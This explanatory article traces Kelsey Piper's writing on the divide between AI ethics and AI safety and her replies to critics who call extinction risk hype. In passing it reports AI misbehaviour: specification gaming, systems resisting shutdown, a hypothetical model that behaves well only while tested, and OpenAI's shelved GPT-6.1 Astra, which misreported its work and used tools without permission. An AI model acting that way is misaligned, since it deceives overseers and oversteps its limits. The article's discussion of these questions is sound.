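# Kelsey Piper on the divide between AI ethics and AI safety

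## Kelsey Piper and the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

Kelsey Piper is an American journalist who has covered artificial intelligence since 2018, first for the news site Vox and since August 2025 for the magazine The Argument. She has written about a quarrel between two groups of researchers who both want to keep AI from doing harm. People in AI ethics study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, exploitation of workers and misinformation. People in AI safety try to prevent catastrophes that much more powerful systems might cause, including human extinction. Piper argued in Vox in August 2022 that the two groups face related problems, and she has since answered critics who think that talk of extinction is mainly advertising for AI companies.

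Piper is connected to the safety side of this quarrel through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence to decide how to do the most good. Its donors are a major source of money for AI safety. Piper founded Stanford Effective Altruism as a student, according to *Kelsey Piper*, a profile on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. She joined Vox in September 2018. On 15 October Vox opened Future Perfect, a section that its author page for Piper describes as "effective-altruism-inspired". The section opened with a 14-month grant of $380,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation, as Nieman Lab reported in *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018).

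"I'm an effective altruist," Piper told a conference in 2019, but she said Future Perfect, the section she wrote for, was "not an EA project". The movement's website published the talk as *Future Perfect: a year of coverage*. She said Future Perfect would report it if GiveWell, a charity evaluator that effective altruists admire, turned out to be buying yachts with its money. She also worried that readers of her AI coverage might take away a simple story, in which tech companies are about to do something stupid and governments should regulate them before they do. She thought it might matter more that anyone who builds advanced AI, whether a company, a government or a nonprofit, will run into technical problems that even strict regulation may not solve.

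*The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, her long explainer of 21 December 2018, tells that second story. Piper began with a harm that AI ethics researchers know well. A program that predicts which convicts will reoffend learns from the records of a justice system biased against Black and low-income people, so its predictions will probably carry the same bias. She then cited Rosie Campbell, of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who regards such cases as small examples of the larger worry that people tell a system to do one thing when they want another. The damage is limited while the systems are limited, but a far more capable system could pursue the wrong goal in ways nobody foresaw. It would also tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal.

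Piper also compared the field to a climate science in which nearly everyone manages today's droughts and wildfires while about 50 people work full time on a plan to reverse climate change. She acknowledged that some research on present-day problems might also help prevent disasters. Still, someone who studied algorithmic bias in 2018 could easily have read the comparison as a complaint that too many people were doing their kind of work.

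Piper left Vox for The Argument, a liberal magazine that Jerusalem Demsas founded. *The left gets a new publication* (Tani, 2025) reported on 17 August 2025 that the magazine would launch the next day with Piper as a staff writer. The Argument's staff page lists her subjects as AI, tech, science and politics.

For some in AI ethics, this career makes Piper a party to the dispute. *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), a Wired essay by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, gives the reasoning most clearly. Gebru does not name Piper, but she objects to effective altruism's donors and to its campus groups, which teach classes on AI safety at universities such as Stanford. Piper founded the Stanford group. She disclosed in her explainer that she gave money in 2017 and 2018 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation in technical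 AI safety. The EA Handbook, a course of readings for newcomers to the movement, includes that explainer in its chapter on AI. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whom Gebru lists among the billionaires behind AI safety, also backs The Argument. A hostile article in The Nation (2025) named both him and Piper, and described the new magazine as "billionaires and the rationalist thinkers who love them".

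### The two communities

Both fields took shape in the mid-2010s, as organisations began to put AI systems to practical use, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). They drew on different traditions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who both asked what would happen if people built a machine more intelligent than themselves. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the worry into five engineering questions:

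- How can designers keep a system from doing damage on the way to its goal?
- How can they stop it from collecting its reward without doing the task?
- How can people supervise work that they cannot easily check?
- How can a system try out new actions without causing accidents?
- How can it cope with conditions unlike those of its training?

Researchers pursue these questions at MIRI, at Campbell's centre in Berkeley, and in teams inside companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

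Victoria Krakovna's list of "specification gaming" examples, which Piper used in her explainer, illustrates the work well. Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, collected cases in which a system did what its designers had asked for but not what they wanted. In one, researchers tried to teach simulated creatures to jump and scored them by how far their feet rose above the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and flipped over, which earned them excellent scores without their ever learning to jump.

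AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers ask whom a system's errors affect, who is accountable for them, and whether the people affected can find out how the system reached its decision. They meet at conferences such as FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). Groups outside universities include the Algorithmic Justice League, Data for Black Lives, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after she left Google.

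Their typical work starts from a system already in use. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and found that it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people. The program's maker disputed the analysis. Simonite (2021) recounts in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the finding made Gebru wonder about her own research. She had matched cars in Google Street View with crime data that biased policing might have distorted. Around the same time she began to advise Joy Buolamwini, an MIT student who had noticed that some face-detection programs worked less well on Black people than on white people.

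According to Roytburg and Miller, the two sides differ in what they consider a failure. Safety researchers tend to see a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers see an unequal society whose inequalities the machine has absorbed and spread, and ask whose objective it was. The two fields are similar in size. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by keyword and counted 2,874 as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics, and only 609 as a mix of the two.

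### Why the names are in dispute

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, criticize each of the usual names for the two sides. They consider "near-term", a common word for the concerns of AI ethics, inaccurate because discrimination and inequality will be around for a long time, and they say it can make those who study them sound short-sighted. They think "long-term" flatters the AI safety side and may be just as inaccurate. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, wants to drop both terms. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, he reasons that expert estimates of the time left until AI can rival human control have shrunk from decades to, often, less than ten years.

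"Ethics" is a poor name for one camp, since effective altruism is itself a position in moral philosophy. "Safety" causes more resentment, because if it refers only to extinction, discriminatory police software isn't a safety issue, even for the people it harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly argues that the field should cover every harm from AI, because focusing only on future catastrophes will prevent less harm and could let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

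"Alignment" usually means the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. Bristow and colleagues object that it can serve as a euphemism, as when someone calls a biased decision about a person's job or credit a "misalignment". The term also doesn't specify which people, or which of their wants. Its usage varies too. Piper in 2022 and Bristow and colleagues use it as a name for the safety camp, while *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that others treat it as a third camp or as a branch of either ethics or safety.

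Bristow and colleagues mainly object to dividing the field into two sides at all. In the stereotype, ethics people think the problems are social, AI is overhyped and developers are responsible for what they build, while safety people think the problems are technical, the hype is justified and competition between companies and states leaves developers limited choice. Real people combine these views freely. Bristow and colleagues accept that the two sides do differ, and think the main difference is how likely each considers an AI that nobody can control. The sides also differ in their values. Safety researchers lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers lean towards protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens. The dispute was heated enough that the three withheld some of their references to protect individuals.

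### From Google to the extinction statement

The quarrel's best-known early episode was a fight between AI ethics researchers and Google that had little to do with AI safety. In November 2020 Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. A vice president, Megan Kacholia, ordered her to retract a new paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues from it. The paper, now famous as "Stochastic Parrots", surveyed the known dangers of large language models, the programs that later powered chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to Simonite, Gebru offered to take her name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and said she would otherwise leave at a later date. On 2 December Google ended her employment immediately.

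Gebru said that Google had fired her, and blamed racism, sexism and censorship. Google said that she had resigned. Jeff Dean, its head of research, called the paper subpar and said that its authors had not followed the approval process. MIT Technology Review reported that more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a protest by 15 December. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader and a co-author of the paper, saying she had violated its conduct and security rules.

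Two years later, in the Wired essay of 30 November 2022, Gebru turned to effective altruism. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just collapsed, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest funders. Gebru argued that wealthy believers in a coming superintelligence had steered AI research towards their own priorities. Her main example was OpenAI. Its founders promised AI that would benefit all of humanity, but by her account its language model GPT-3 started a race to build ever larger models, which produce large amounts of hateful text and disinformation. She also cited Anthropic, which presented itself as a safety company and had raised $704 million, most of it, she wrote, from effective altruist billionaires. This was a more serious charge than neglect of present harms, because Gebru held that money given in the name of safety was paying for the harmful systems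 themselves.

That same month Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other" and compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. Häggström retells the joke and finds it exaggerated, but truer than one might wish.

The quarrel reached the general public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. This open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk. The letter cited twelve pieces of research in support, including "Stochastic Parrots".

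Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major replied on 31 March in the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted by Fox Business in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, 2023). They wrote that the harms are "real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations, and that regulators should therefore work on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, 2023).

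Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper does not mean claiming its authors' support for the whole letter. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the letter cited, did not fit neatly on either side. She shared the concern about existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change, but told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks".

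On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in California, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not ask for a pause or propose any measures. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman and Hassabis ran companies that were building the most advanced AI systems of the day, which strengthened the suspicion that such warnings are a form of marketing.

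The division has continued after these episodes. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) still call it persistent and distinguish four ways researchers deal with it: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalized coexistence and critical bridging. They favour critical bridging, which means looking for problems that both communities need to solve. Piper had tried something similar in August 2022, three months before Gebru's essay.

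## Piper's 2022 case that the two camps share a problem

Piper described the two groups in a Vox article, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (10 August 2022). She wrote that AI ethics teams work mainly on data privacy and on bias, as when a woman gets a lower credit card limit than an equally qualified man. AI alignment teams, her name for the safety camp, fear that humanity will hand its future to machines whose goals it doesn't understand or control. Piper thought the two groups often work on similar problems, and she tried to explain why they dislike each other anyway.

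### The argument step by step

Her first, practical reason is that both groups need to see inside AI models. A modern model learns from data instead of following written rules, so its developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, can help ethics researchers find where a model discriminates or misleads. It is also one way safety researchers hope to learn what a system is really aiming at.

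Piper wrote that alignment is, in some ways, "just the problem of AI bias writ (terrifyingly) large". In both cases, society gives decisions to systems that it doesn't fully understand and can't always audit, and lawmakers know too little about them to regulate them well. The difference is how much power the systems have. She called the AI of 2022 "stupid" in a sense, because it had a narrow scope and a poor model of the world, and it had little connection to the levers of power. It did harm mostly by repeating the prejudices in its training data or serving people who meant harm. But teams were working hard to remove each of these limits, and some were trying to build AI-powered drones, bombs and factories.

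Ethics researchers thought the safety camp ignored real problems and obsessed over future ones that might never come. Safety researchers suspected that much of the ethics work inside companies was public relations that let a company say it cared while carrying on as before. Piper added that some safety researchers say the same of their own colleagues. The most pessimistic view she reported is that nearly all work on ethics, safety and alignment helps build stronger AI and gives it better publicity.

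This view has some basis. OpenAI's alignment researchers trained InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3, to follow people's instructions more closely, which made it both easier to steer and a better product. In her essay three months later, Gebru made a similar accusation about money given in the name of safety, but Piper's pessimists also apply theirs to ethics work.

Piper thought the quarrel was unnecessary. She compared it with climate research, where people who study today's heat waves don't usually condemn those who study the distant effects of warming, and people who model the worst cases don't tell heat wave researchers they are wasting their time. Her 2018 climate comparison had favoured the few people working on the long-term problem, but this one treats both kinds of research as legitimate. The comparison is common among people who worry about extinction, according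 to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, an article about the same dispute.

Piper suggested that AI research differs from climate research because the public understands so little about AI that attention and money feel scarce. Researchers then see a project they consider misguided as a threat, because any support it gets seems to come at the expense of their own work. Her explanation works even if attention only feels scarce. The researchers' weak position inside companies makes the conflict worse. Ethics staff often work in isolation and have to fight for their colleagues to take them seriously, and people who fear that they will achieve nothing have little patience with rivals.

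She ended by discussing the people in charge. Some, she wrote, dismiss safety concerns because they sincerely believe that AI will do great good and that delay would be wrong. Others don't expect AI to change very much. But some know how powerful AI is likely to become and cynically reject oversight because they consider themselves superior to any institution that might hold them to account. This is the closest she comes in the article to naming an opponent that both camps share.

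### One audit, two camps

An invented case shows how far the two camps' problems overlap. A bank trains a model on its past loan decisions and uses it to decide on new applications. An auditor picks 1,000 men and 1,000 women with matching incomes, debts and repayment records, and finds that the model approves 700 of the men and 600 of the women. The gap is good evidence of discrimination, and the auditor found it without looking inside the model.

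Finding the cause takes more access. Suppose the model never received the applicants' sex but gives great weight to unbroken employment, and more of the women than the men had stopped work for a time after having a child. An ethics researcher would call this indirect discrimination, while a safety researcher would call it a badly specified objective, because the bank wanted to know who would repay but trained the model to copy its old loan officers. Both would need access to the model and its training data, permission to publish, and a duty on the bank to respond. One person can also have both interests. *Can Humanity Survive AI* notes that Sam Bowman, an AI professor who signed the 2023 extinction statement, has done research to reveal and reduce algorithmic bias and reviews papers for the main AI ethics conference.

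The audit doesn't show what would be fair, though. If women in the area earn less and for that reason repay less often, the bank generally can't both approve equal shares of men and women and hold everyone to the same expected rate of repayment. Choosing between the two is a question of justice, and so is what the bank owes to the women it has already turned down. Ethics researchers have worked on such questions for years, and safety research has little to add.

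Safety researchers also have a worry that the bank's case doesn't raise. The lending model treats an auditor's test application like any other, but a much more capable system might notice that it was being tested and behave well until the test was over. An auditor who compared its decisions would then find nothing wrong. Piper made much the same distinction in a Vox article of November 2022. She expected companies to make some progress on bias by training their systems not to say racist or violent things, but she thought that good outward behaviour might be much easier to achieve than a system that really pursues its users' goals and doesn't lie about its intentions. This weakens her August claim that alignment is bias on a larger scale, because some of the methods that reduce visible bias could leave the deeper problem untouched, or hide it.

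Bad audits are another risk to both camps. Ezra Klein, a Vox co-founder who is now a New York Times columnist, discussed them in July 2023 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists. He liked the idea of audits, but after talking to some auditors he was far from convinced that anyone understood the models well enough to do them properly. He worried about "audit-washing", in which a company cites a passed audit as proof that its system is fine. A rejected borrower and a researcher worried about extinction would both be worse off if regulators believed the company.

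### What the article leaves out

Piper's argument fits privacy and bias better than it fits other parts of AI ethics. Ethics researchers also study labour, including the low-paid workers who label training data and sift through violent material so that a model will not repeat it. Interpretability doesn't help with this research, because nothing inside a model shows what those workers earned. A reader who knew AI ethics only from Piper's article would overestimate how much the two camps overlap.

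Piper also didn't propose a law or institution that both camps could campaign for. Klein suggested some in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought it was politically possible to win a rule requiring companies to be able to explain their systems, at least for certain uses. Such a rule would also slow the companies down, because they don't yet know how to meet it. Senator Chuck Schumer had put explainability into his framework for AI legislation even though people told him it might be impossible. An ethics researcher could support the rule because people refused a loan deserve to know why, and a safety researcher could support it because it would slow the companies down. Klein also favoured making developers liable for harms they should reasonably have foreseen.

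Piper gives the company leaders only a few lines, as background to the quarrel. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) gives them more weight. It distinguishes people who fear far-future risks, people alarmed by today's chatbots and deepfakes, and a third faction that cares about profit and national security. This division makes it easier to ask whether two of the factions have a common interest in restraining the third.

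Piper mostly implied that the two camps share a problem, through her remarks on audits, uninformed lawmakers and arrogant executives. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the EA Forum, argues this openly, on the grounds that the root cause of AI's harms, existential or otherwise, is that companies can make decisions affecting huge numbers of people without oversight. The post cites as evidence Google's dismissal of prominent ethics researchers and Microsoft's dismissal of an entire ethics team. The lack of oversight seems a firmer basis for an alliance than interpretability, because it also covers labour and people can agree it is a problem without accepting a forecast about superintelligence.

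One reader of the post objected that wind farms harm wildlife but are still worth building. Similarly, if the risk of human extinction from AI is small, AI's current harms may not justify opposing AI companies altogether. So an alliance based on accountability could stay united while demanding outside oversight, which is reasonable to ask of any industry that harms people. But it might well split over a proposal to stop building advanced AI.

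### Three objections

In a reply on the EA Forum, one writer argued that Piper's conclusion was true even though her arguments were false. The writer thought that the two problems differ in kind. The harm from a biased system is limited, and extinction is outside the scope of research on bias. A powerful, badly aligned system could do almost anything, most of it unrelated to discrimination. The writer also worried that training might give a system goals other than those its designers had rewarded, and that making its lending decisions fair would not prevent this. The comparison with climate change did not convince the writer either. Governments know how to cut emissions, and the United States had just passed a law expected to cut its own by 40 percent, whereas nobody had a solution for alignment. Warming is also unlikely to cause extinction, while many safety researchers expect disaster from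 advanced AI unless someone finds a way to prevent it. The writer still wanted the camps to cooperate, much as people with different values can trade.

The reply is right that someone could solve bias and leave alignment unsolved. Piper's practical point still holds, because different problems can need the same tools, and the writer admitted that much better interpretability tools would make them far more optimistic about alignment. The writer also took Gebru's dismissal as a warning that if Google could brush aside a concern as widely understood as racism, researchers with stranger worries could expect to be taken even less seriously. That is a good reason for the two camps to support each other, even if their problems have nothing in common.

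The offer might not tempt an ethics researcher. The writer also says in the reply that an advanced AI that merely reproduced America's systemic racism would be among the best 0.01 percent of outcomes. Anyone who has spent a career fighting that racism could reasonably wonder what such an ally would give up in a negotiation.

Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", objected to the common description of the dispute as a "schism" because the word assumes a unity that never existed (*Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical*, 2023). The history supports her. Roytburg and Miller use the word "schism", yet they describe two communities that developed in relative isolation, and they found that over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. The papers they studied date from 2020 onwards and so can't prove that the fields were never closer, but the fields' separate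 intellectual roots make an earlier closeness unlikely.

Piper's word "factions" also suggests that the two camps were once one group. Her main argument doesn't depend on that, since two groups with no shared history can still need the same audit. Bender's objection is a bigger problem for the climate analogy. Researchers who study heat waves and researchers who study worst cases rely on the same physics and much of the same data, and both would gain if the world cut emissions. Perhaps they get along because they share a science, not because there is enough public attention for both. If so, more public interest in AI wouldn't make the AI camps get along in the same way.

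Klein made the remark in answer to a listener of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who found the tension odd because people who worry about different harms from the same thing are usually allies. He was not discussing Piper's article, but the listener's puzzle was similar to hers. Klein doubted the premise, saying he often finds that "the deepest political divisions are between the people nearest to each other". On this view, the similarities Piper pointed out might even worsen the conflict.

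He then questioned whether the two camps are dealing with the same thing, an objection that is harder for Piper to answer. As he understood it, they disagree about what AI is. Many ethics researchers think talk of superintelligence is part of a hype system that directs money to a handful of companies. Many safety researchers think bias is a real problem, but a small one compared with everyone dying. Piper's claim that AI won't stay stupid is one side's position in this disagreement, so it can't settle it.

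Klein thought legislation could narrow the divide. He expected that something would eventually go wrong, such as a death, a failure of critical infrastructure or an enormous scam, and that Congress would then start to legislate. He thought people who have to agree on the text of a law find more in common than people taking positions in a debate, and he already saw the two sides moving a little closer. They could agree that a company must test a system before release even if they expected very different results.

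### What Piper said afterwards

Piper's November 2022 article was less conciliatory. She wrote that regulators had begun to respond to discrimination and bias, but that it was long past time to stop waiting until AI's dangers were obvious before dealing with them. She also complained that people who think AI will never be powerful had often ended up on the same side as tech companies, because the sceptics oppose safety regulation as pointless and the companies oppose it because it would slow them down. This reverses the accusation that the safety camp serves the industry. But it doesn't fit Gebru or Bender, who doubt the talk of superintelligence and still want strict regulation.

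In March 2023 Piper was a guest on *The Ezra Klein Show*. The summary of the episode, *Freaked Out?*, lists whether AI systems have coherent goals, whether the first disasters will be small enough to learn from, whether to slow AI down, and why Piper had become more hopeful about regulators, but it does not list the quarrel with AI ethics.

She also appeared in the first episode of Vox's 2025 podcast series *Good Robot*, which also ran on The TED AI Show as *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025). She explained that Yudkowsky had claimed both that people could build an AI smarter than humans, which would change the world, and that getting it right would be extraordinarily difficult. Many people believed only the first claim. The narrator calls the result a schism among believers in superintelligence. The word fits here, because Altman has credited Yudkowsky with inspiring him to start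 OpenAI. That influence is also strong evidence for the pessimists of 2022, since a warning about powerful AI helped to create a company that builds it. Piper did not talk about AI ethics in the episode, and the host left the ethicists for the next one.

Piper's most consequential work on accountability came in May 2024. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Piper (2024) revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or admit that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. Altman acknowledged the equity clause the next day and said he hadn't known about it. Piper then reported in a second Vox article that his signature was on company documents with such provisions. Gizmodo highlighted from the same leak that some employees had only a week to decide whether to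 sign. OpenAI later released some former staff from the agreements, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. In her first article, Piper argued that outsiders can hardly hold a company to account if its former employees may say only that they resigned. People in AI ethics would recognise that concern, but she did not mention the field or connect the story to the two camps. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* did compare the events at OpenAI with what happened on Google's AI ethics team after Gebru's dismissal.

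## Her replies to critics who call extinction risk hype

Critics who call extinction risk hype usually make one or both of two charges. The first is that talk of extinction serves AI companies by making their products seem powerful and helping them shape regulation in their favour. The second is that AI is too weak or too oversold for catastrophe to be worth attention. Many critics make both charges because, if AI is weak, its makers must have some other reason for warning people about it. Piper answered the first charge in 2023 and the second in several pieces between 2024 and 2026.

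### The marketing charge

Alex Hanna, the research director of DAIR, and Emily Bender made the charge of hype in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in February 2024. They objected to the extinction statement of May 2023 and to the "toothless" voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden that summer. In their view, both drew attention to imaginary dangers and away from wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care. They added that the companies support their warnings with research that outsiders can't check, because OpenAI won't describe GPT-4's training data. They said people who fear doom then cite this research as evidence of the models' power.

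Lazar, Howard and Narayanan were more careful in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the same day as the extinction statement. They accepted that some future AI might go rogue, but objected to who was giving the warning. The greatest dangers of past technologies, they wrote, came from people who used them to gather power and wealth. They argued that the industry leaders who signed the statement were in the best position to do the same, and that the rules those leaders proposed would strengthen that position. Such people, they wrote, want to profit from bringing fire and also be "trusted as the firefighters". As a test of sincerity, they proposed that anyone who believes today's systems or their immediate successors might kill everybody should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

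Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, based a June 2026 New York Times essay, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, on that test. Anthropic had just said in a report that AI might be getting closer to designing its own successors, and that people could lose control of it. According to Newport, Anthropic favoured slowing down if possible, but suggested it would have to keep going as long as less cautious developers did. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames and that the company could do nothing about it.

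Newport sees only two explanations for the companies' warnings. If the companies believe them, they have a duty to stop at once and lobby for their rivals to stop too. If they don't, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of a few shareholders. They might want to look powerful before selling shares to the public, or to attract engineers from a Silicon Valley culture where such fears are common. He also mentions the investor David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would hold back smaller competitors.

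### Piper's answer in Asterisk

Piper answered an early version of the marketing charge in *A Field Guide to AI Safety*, an essay published in the magazine Asterisk in June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement. She thought it was a mistake to call extinction risk a decoy, because the worry is about as old as computers. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1965 his colleague I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine designs a better one. None of the companies now building the most advanced AI existed then. Piper also wrote that these companies pay attention to safety largely because researchers with no financial stake in AI pressed them to, and that some of those researchers would prefer AI not to exist.

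Piper spends most of the essay explaining why people would build something they think could kill everyone. She says they disagree about what the danger is. Yudkowsky and his followers expect AI to improve itself suddenly, before anyone can learn from mistakes, so they think people should stop building it. Researchers around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, expect more gradual progress and hope to improve their methods on weaker systems first. Many engineers at the AI companies think the problem will be fairly easy.

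This adds a third explanation to Newport's two, because an engineer can believe in the danger and also believe that their own work reduces it. Newport would probably call that an excuse. He notes that when the American biotech industry worried about genetic engineering in the 1990s, it lobbied for limits and did not rush to clone people before China could. That is a good argument about what AI companies ought to do, but it doesn't show that they are lying. A company's refusal to stop is weak evidence about what it believes. As one reader of Newport's *Dear AI Companies*, a summary on his website, pointed out, fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business was dangerous and carried on anyway.

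Piper advised readers who find extinction risk too convenient for AI companies to look at people who think every existing AI lab is committing "an ongoing indefensible moral evil". This is her best point, and later events have strengthened it, because two people have left AI companies with warnings that nobody would write to advertise a former employer. Fortune (2026) reports that Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

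Her historical point proves less. It shows that AI companies did not invent the fear of machines taking over, but they can still exploit it, just as a firm that sells burglar alarms has reason to make customers nervous. The firm's motive doesn't make burglars imaginary, though. Likewise, proof that every warning from OpenAI was cynical would reveal something important about the company, but it would not be evidence about whether people can control a machine more capable than themselves.

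The independent researchers were also less separate from the industry than Piper's summary suggests. She notes in her essay that Paul Christiano, whom she groups with Open Philanthropy, helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they would rate highly. The pessimists of 2022 complained about this kind of safety work because it also gave the companies a better product.

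It isn't clear that frightening people is good for business. According to a summary of Newport's May podcast episode, *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?* (2026), the doom messages seemed to be bad for the companies, and coming share offerings were one reason they had begun to drop them. In his essay a month later, Newport treated the share offerings as a possible motive for the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which was about to publish its prospectus, was promising customers 85 percent fewer safety interventions on medical and biology questions. OpenAI was further from selling shares and sounded more worried. If fear attracted investors, Anthropic should have sounded more worried than OpenAI. Still, critics have a fair reason to doubt the sincerity of a company that changes its tone as a share sale approaches.

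Piper closed by arguing that if experts disagreed this much about whether a plane would land safely, nobody would let it take off, even though a plane carries only about 200 people and AI could endanger 8 billion. She concluded that the decision to build very powerful AI should not be left to whoever can build it first. Her comparison assumes that the worried people are experts on the right subject, which Hanna and Bender deny. Aviation experts can also learn from a long record of crashes, while no AI has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale Piper has in mind.

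Her conclusion is easier to accept than the comparison, and some of her opponents come close to sharing it. Lazar and colleagues ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such systems. Newport wants the government to make its voluntary safety assessments mandatory and call the bluff of any company that boasts about how destructive its products are. These assessments would be useful whether or not the companies mean what they say.

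### The model that OpenAI shelved

A warning costs a company little, so an expensive decision is better evidence of what it believes. OpenAI made one in September 2026, when it dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet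 the bar".

A sympathetic reader can see this as OpenAI acting on its warnings. The company gave up a more capable product in a very competitive market and told the public that the product had deceived people. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also paused parts of its work on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

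A sceptic could reply that the sacrifice was small. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before the announcement. Customers therefore had new models to buy, and OpenAI said its future models would be even more capable. The news coverage also publicised how advanced the cancelled model was.

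Another, simpler explanation is commercial, since few businesses want an assistant that misreports its work and uses software without permission. Piper wrote in Asterisk that some researchers hope companies will solve alignment along the way, because they won't be able to sell systems that don't do as people ask.

The decision counts against the idea that OpenAI's safety tests are only for show, since a test that stops a launch has a real effect. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders fear extinction, because ordinary concern for customers would explain it just as well. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be making it. Piper makes the same objection, which applies even when a company chooses well.

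### The capability charge

Hanna and Bender also think the technology is far weaker than its makers say. They write that language models produce fluent text without understanding it and cannot reason. They compare the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that answer any question with a stock phrase. If they are right, making the models bigger will not give them understanding or the ability to reason.

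Piper took up a milder version of the criticism in *How AI's booms and busts are a distraction*, a Vox newsletter of August 2024. AI companies had delayed new models, and commercial uses were slow to appear. Piper thought it plausible that the next round of very expensive models would disappoint investors, but she said her case for AI safety was older than ChatGPT and didn't depend on its success. She saw no reason to think it impossible to build a machine that reasons as well as a person, and much faster. She argued that people will keep trying to build one because it would be worth a great deal of money, and that nobody knows how to supervise such a machine if it can act in the world on its own. In her view, if one company promises a dangerously powerful system and fails, the public has gained time to prepare.

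Piper illustrated the point with two people who are supposed to disagree. Gary Marcus is one of the loudest critics of generative AI, yet she said he tends to tell her that superintelligence is possible and will need some new approach combined with language models. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, thinks a powerful AI might run on a language model as a car runs on an engine, with many other parts around it. Piper often found it hard to see a significant difference between these views.

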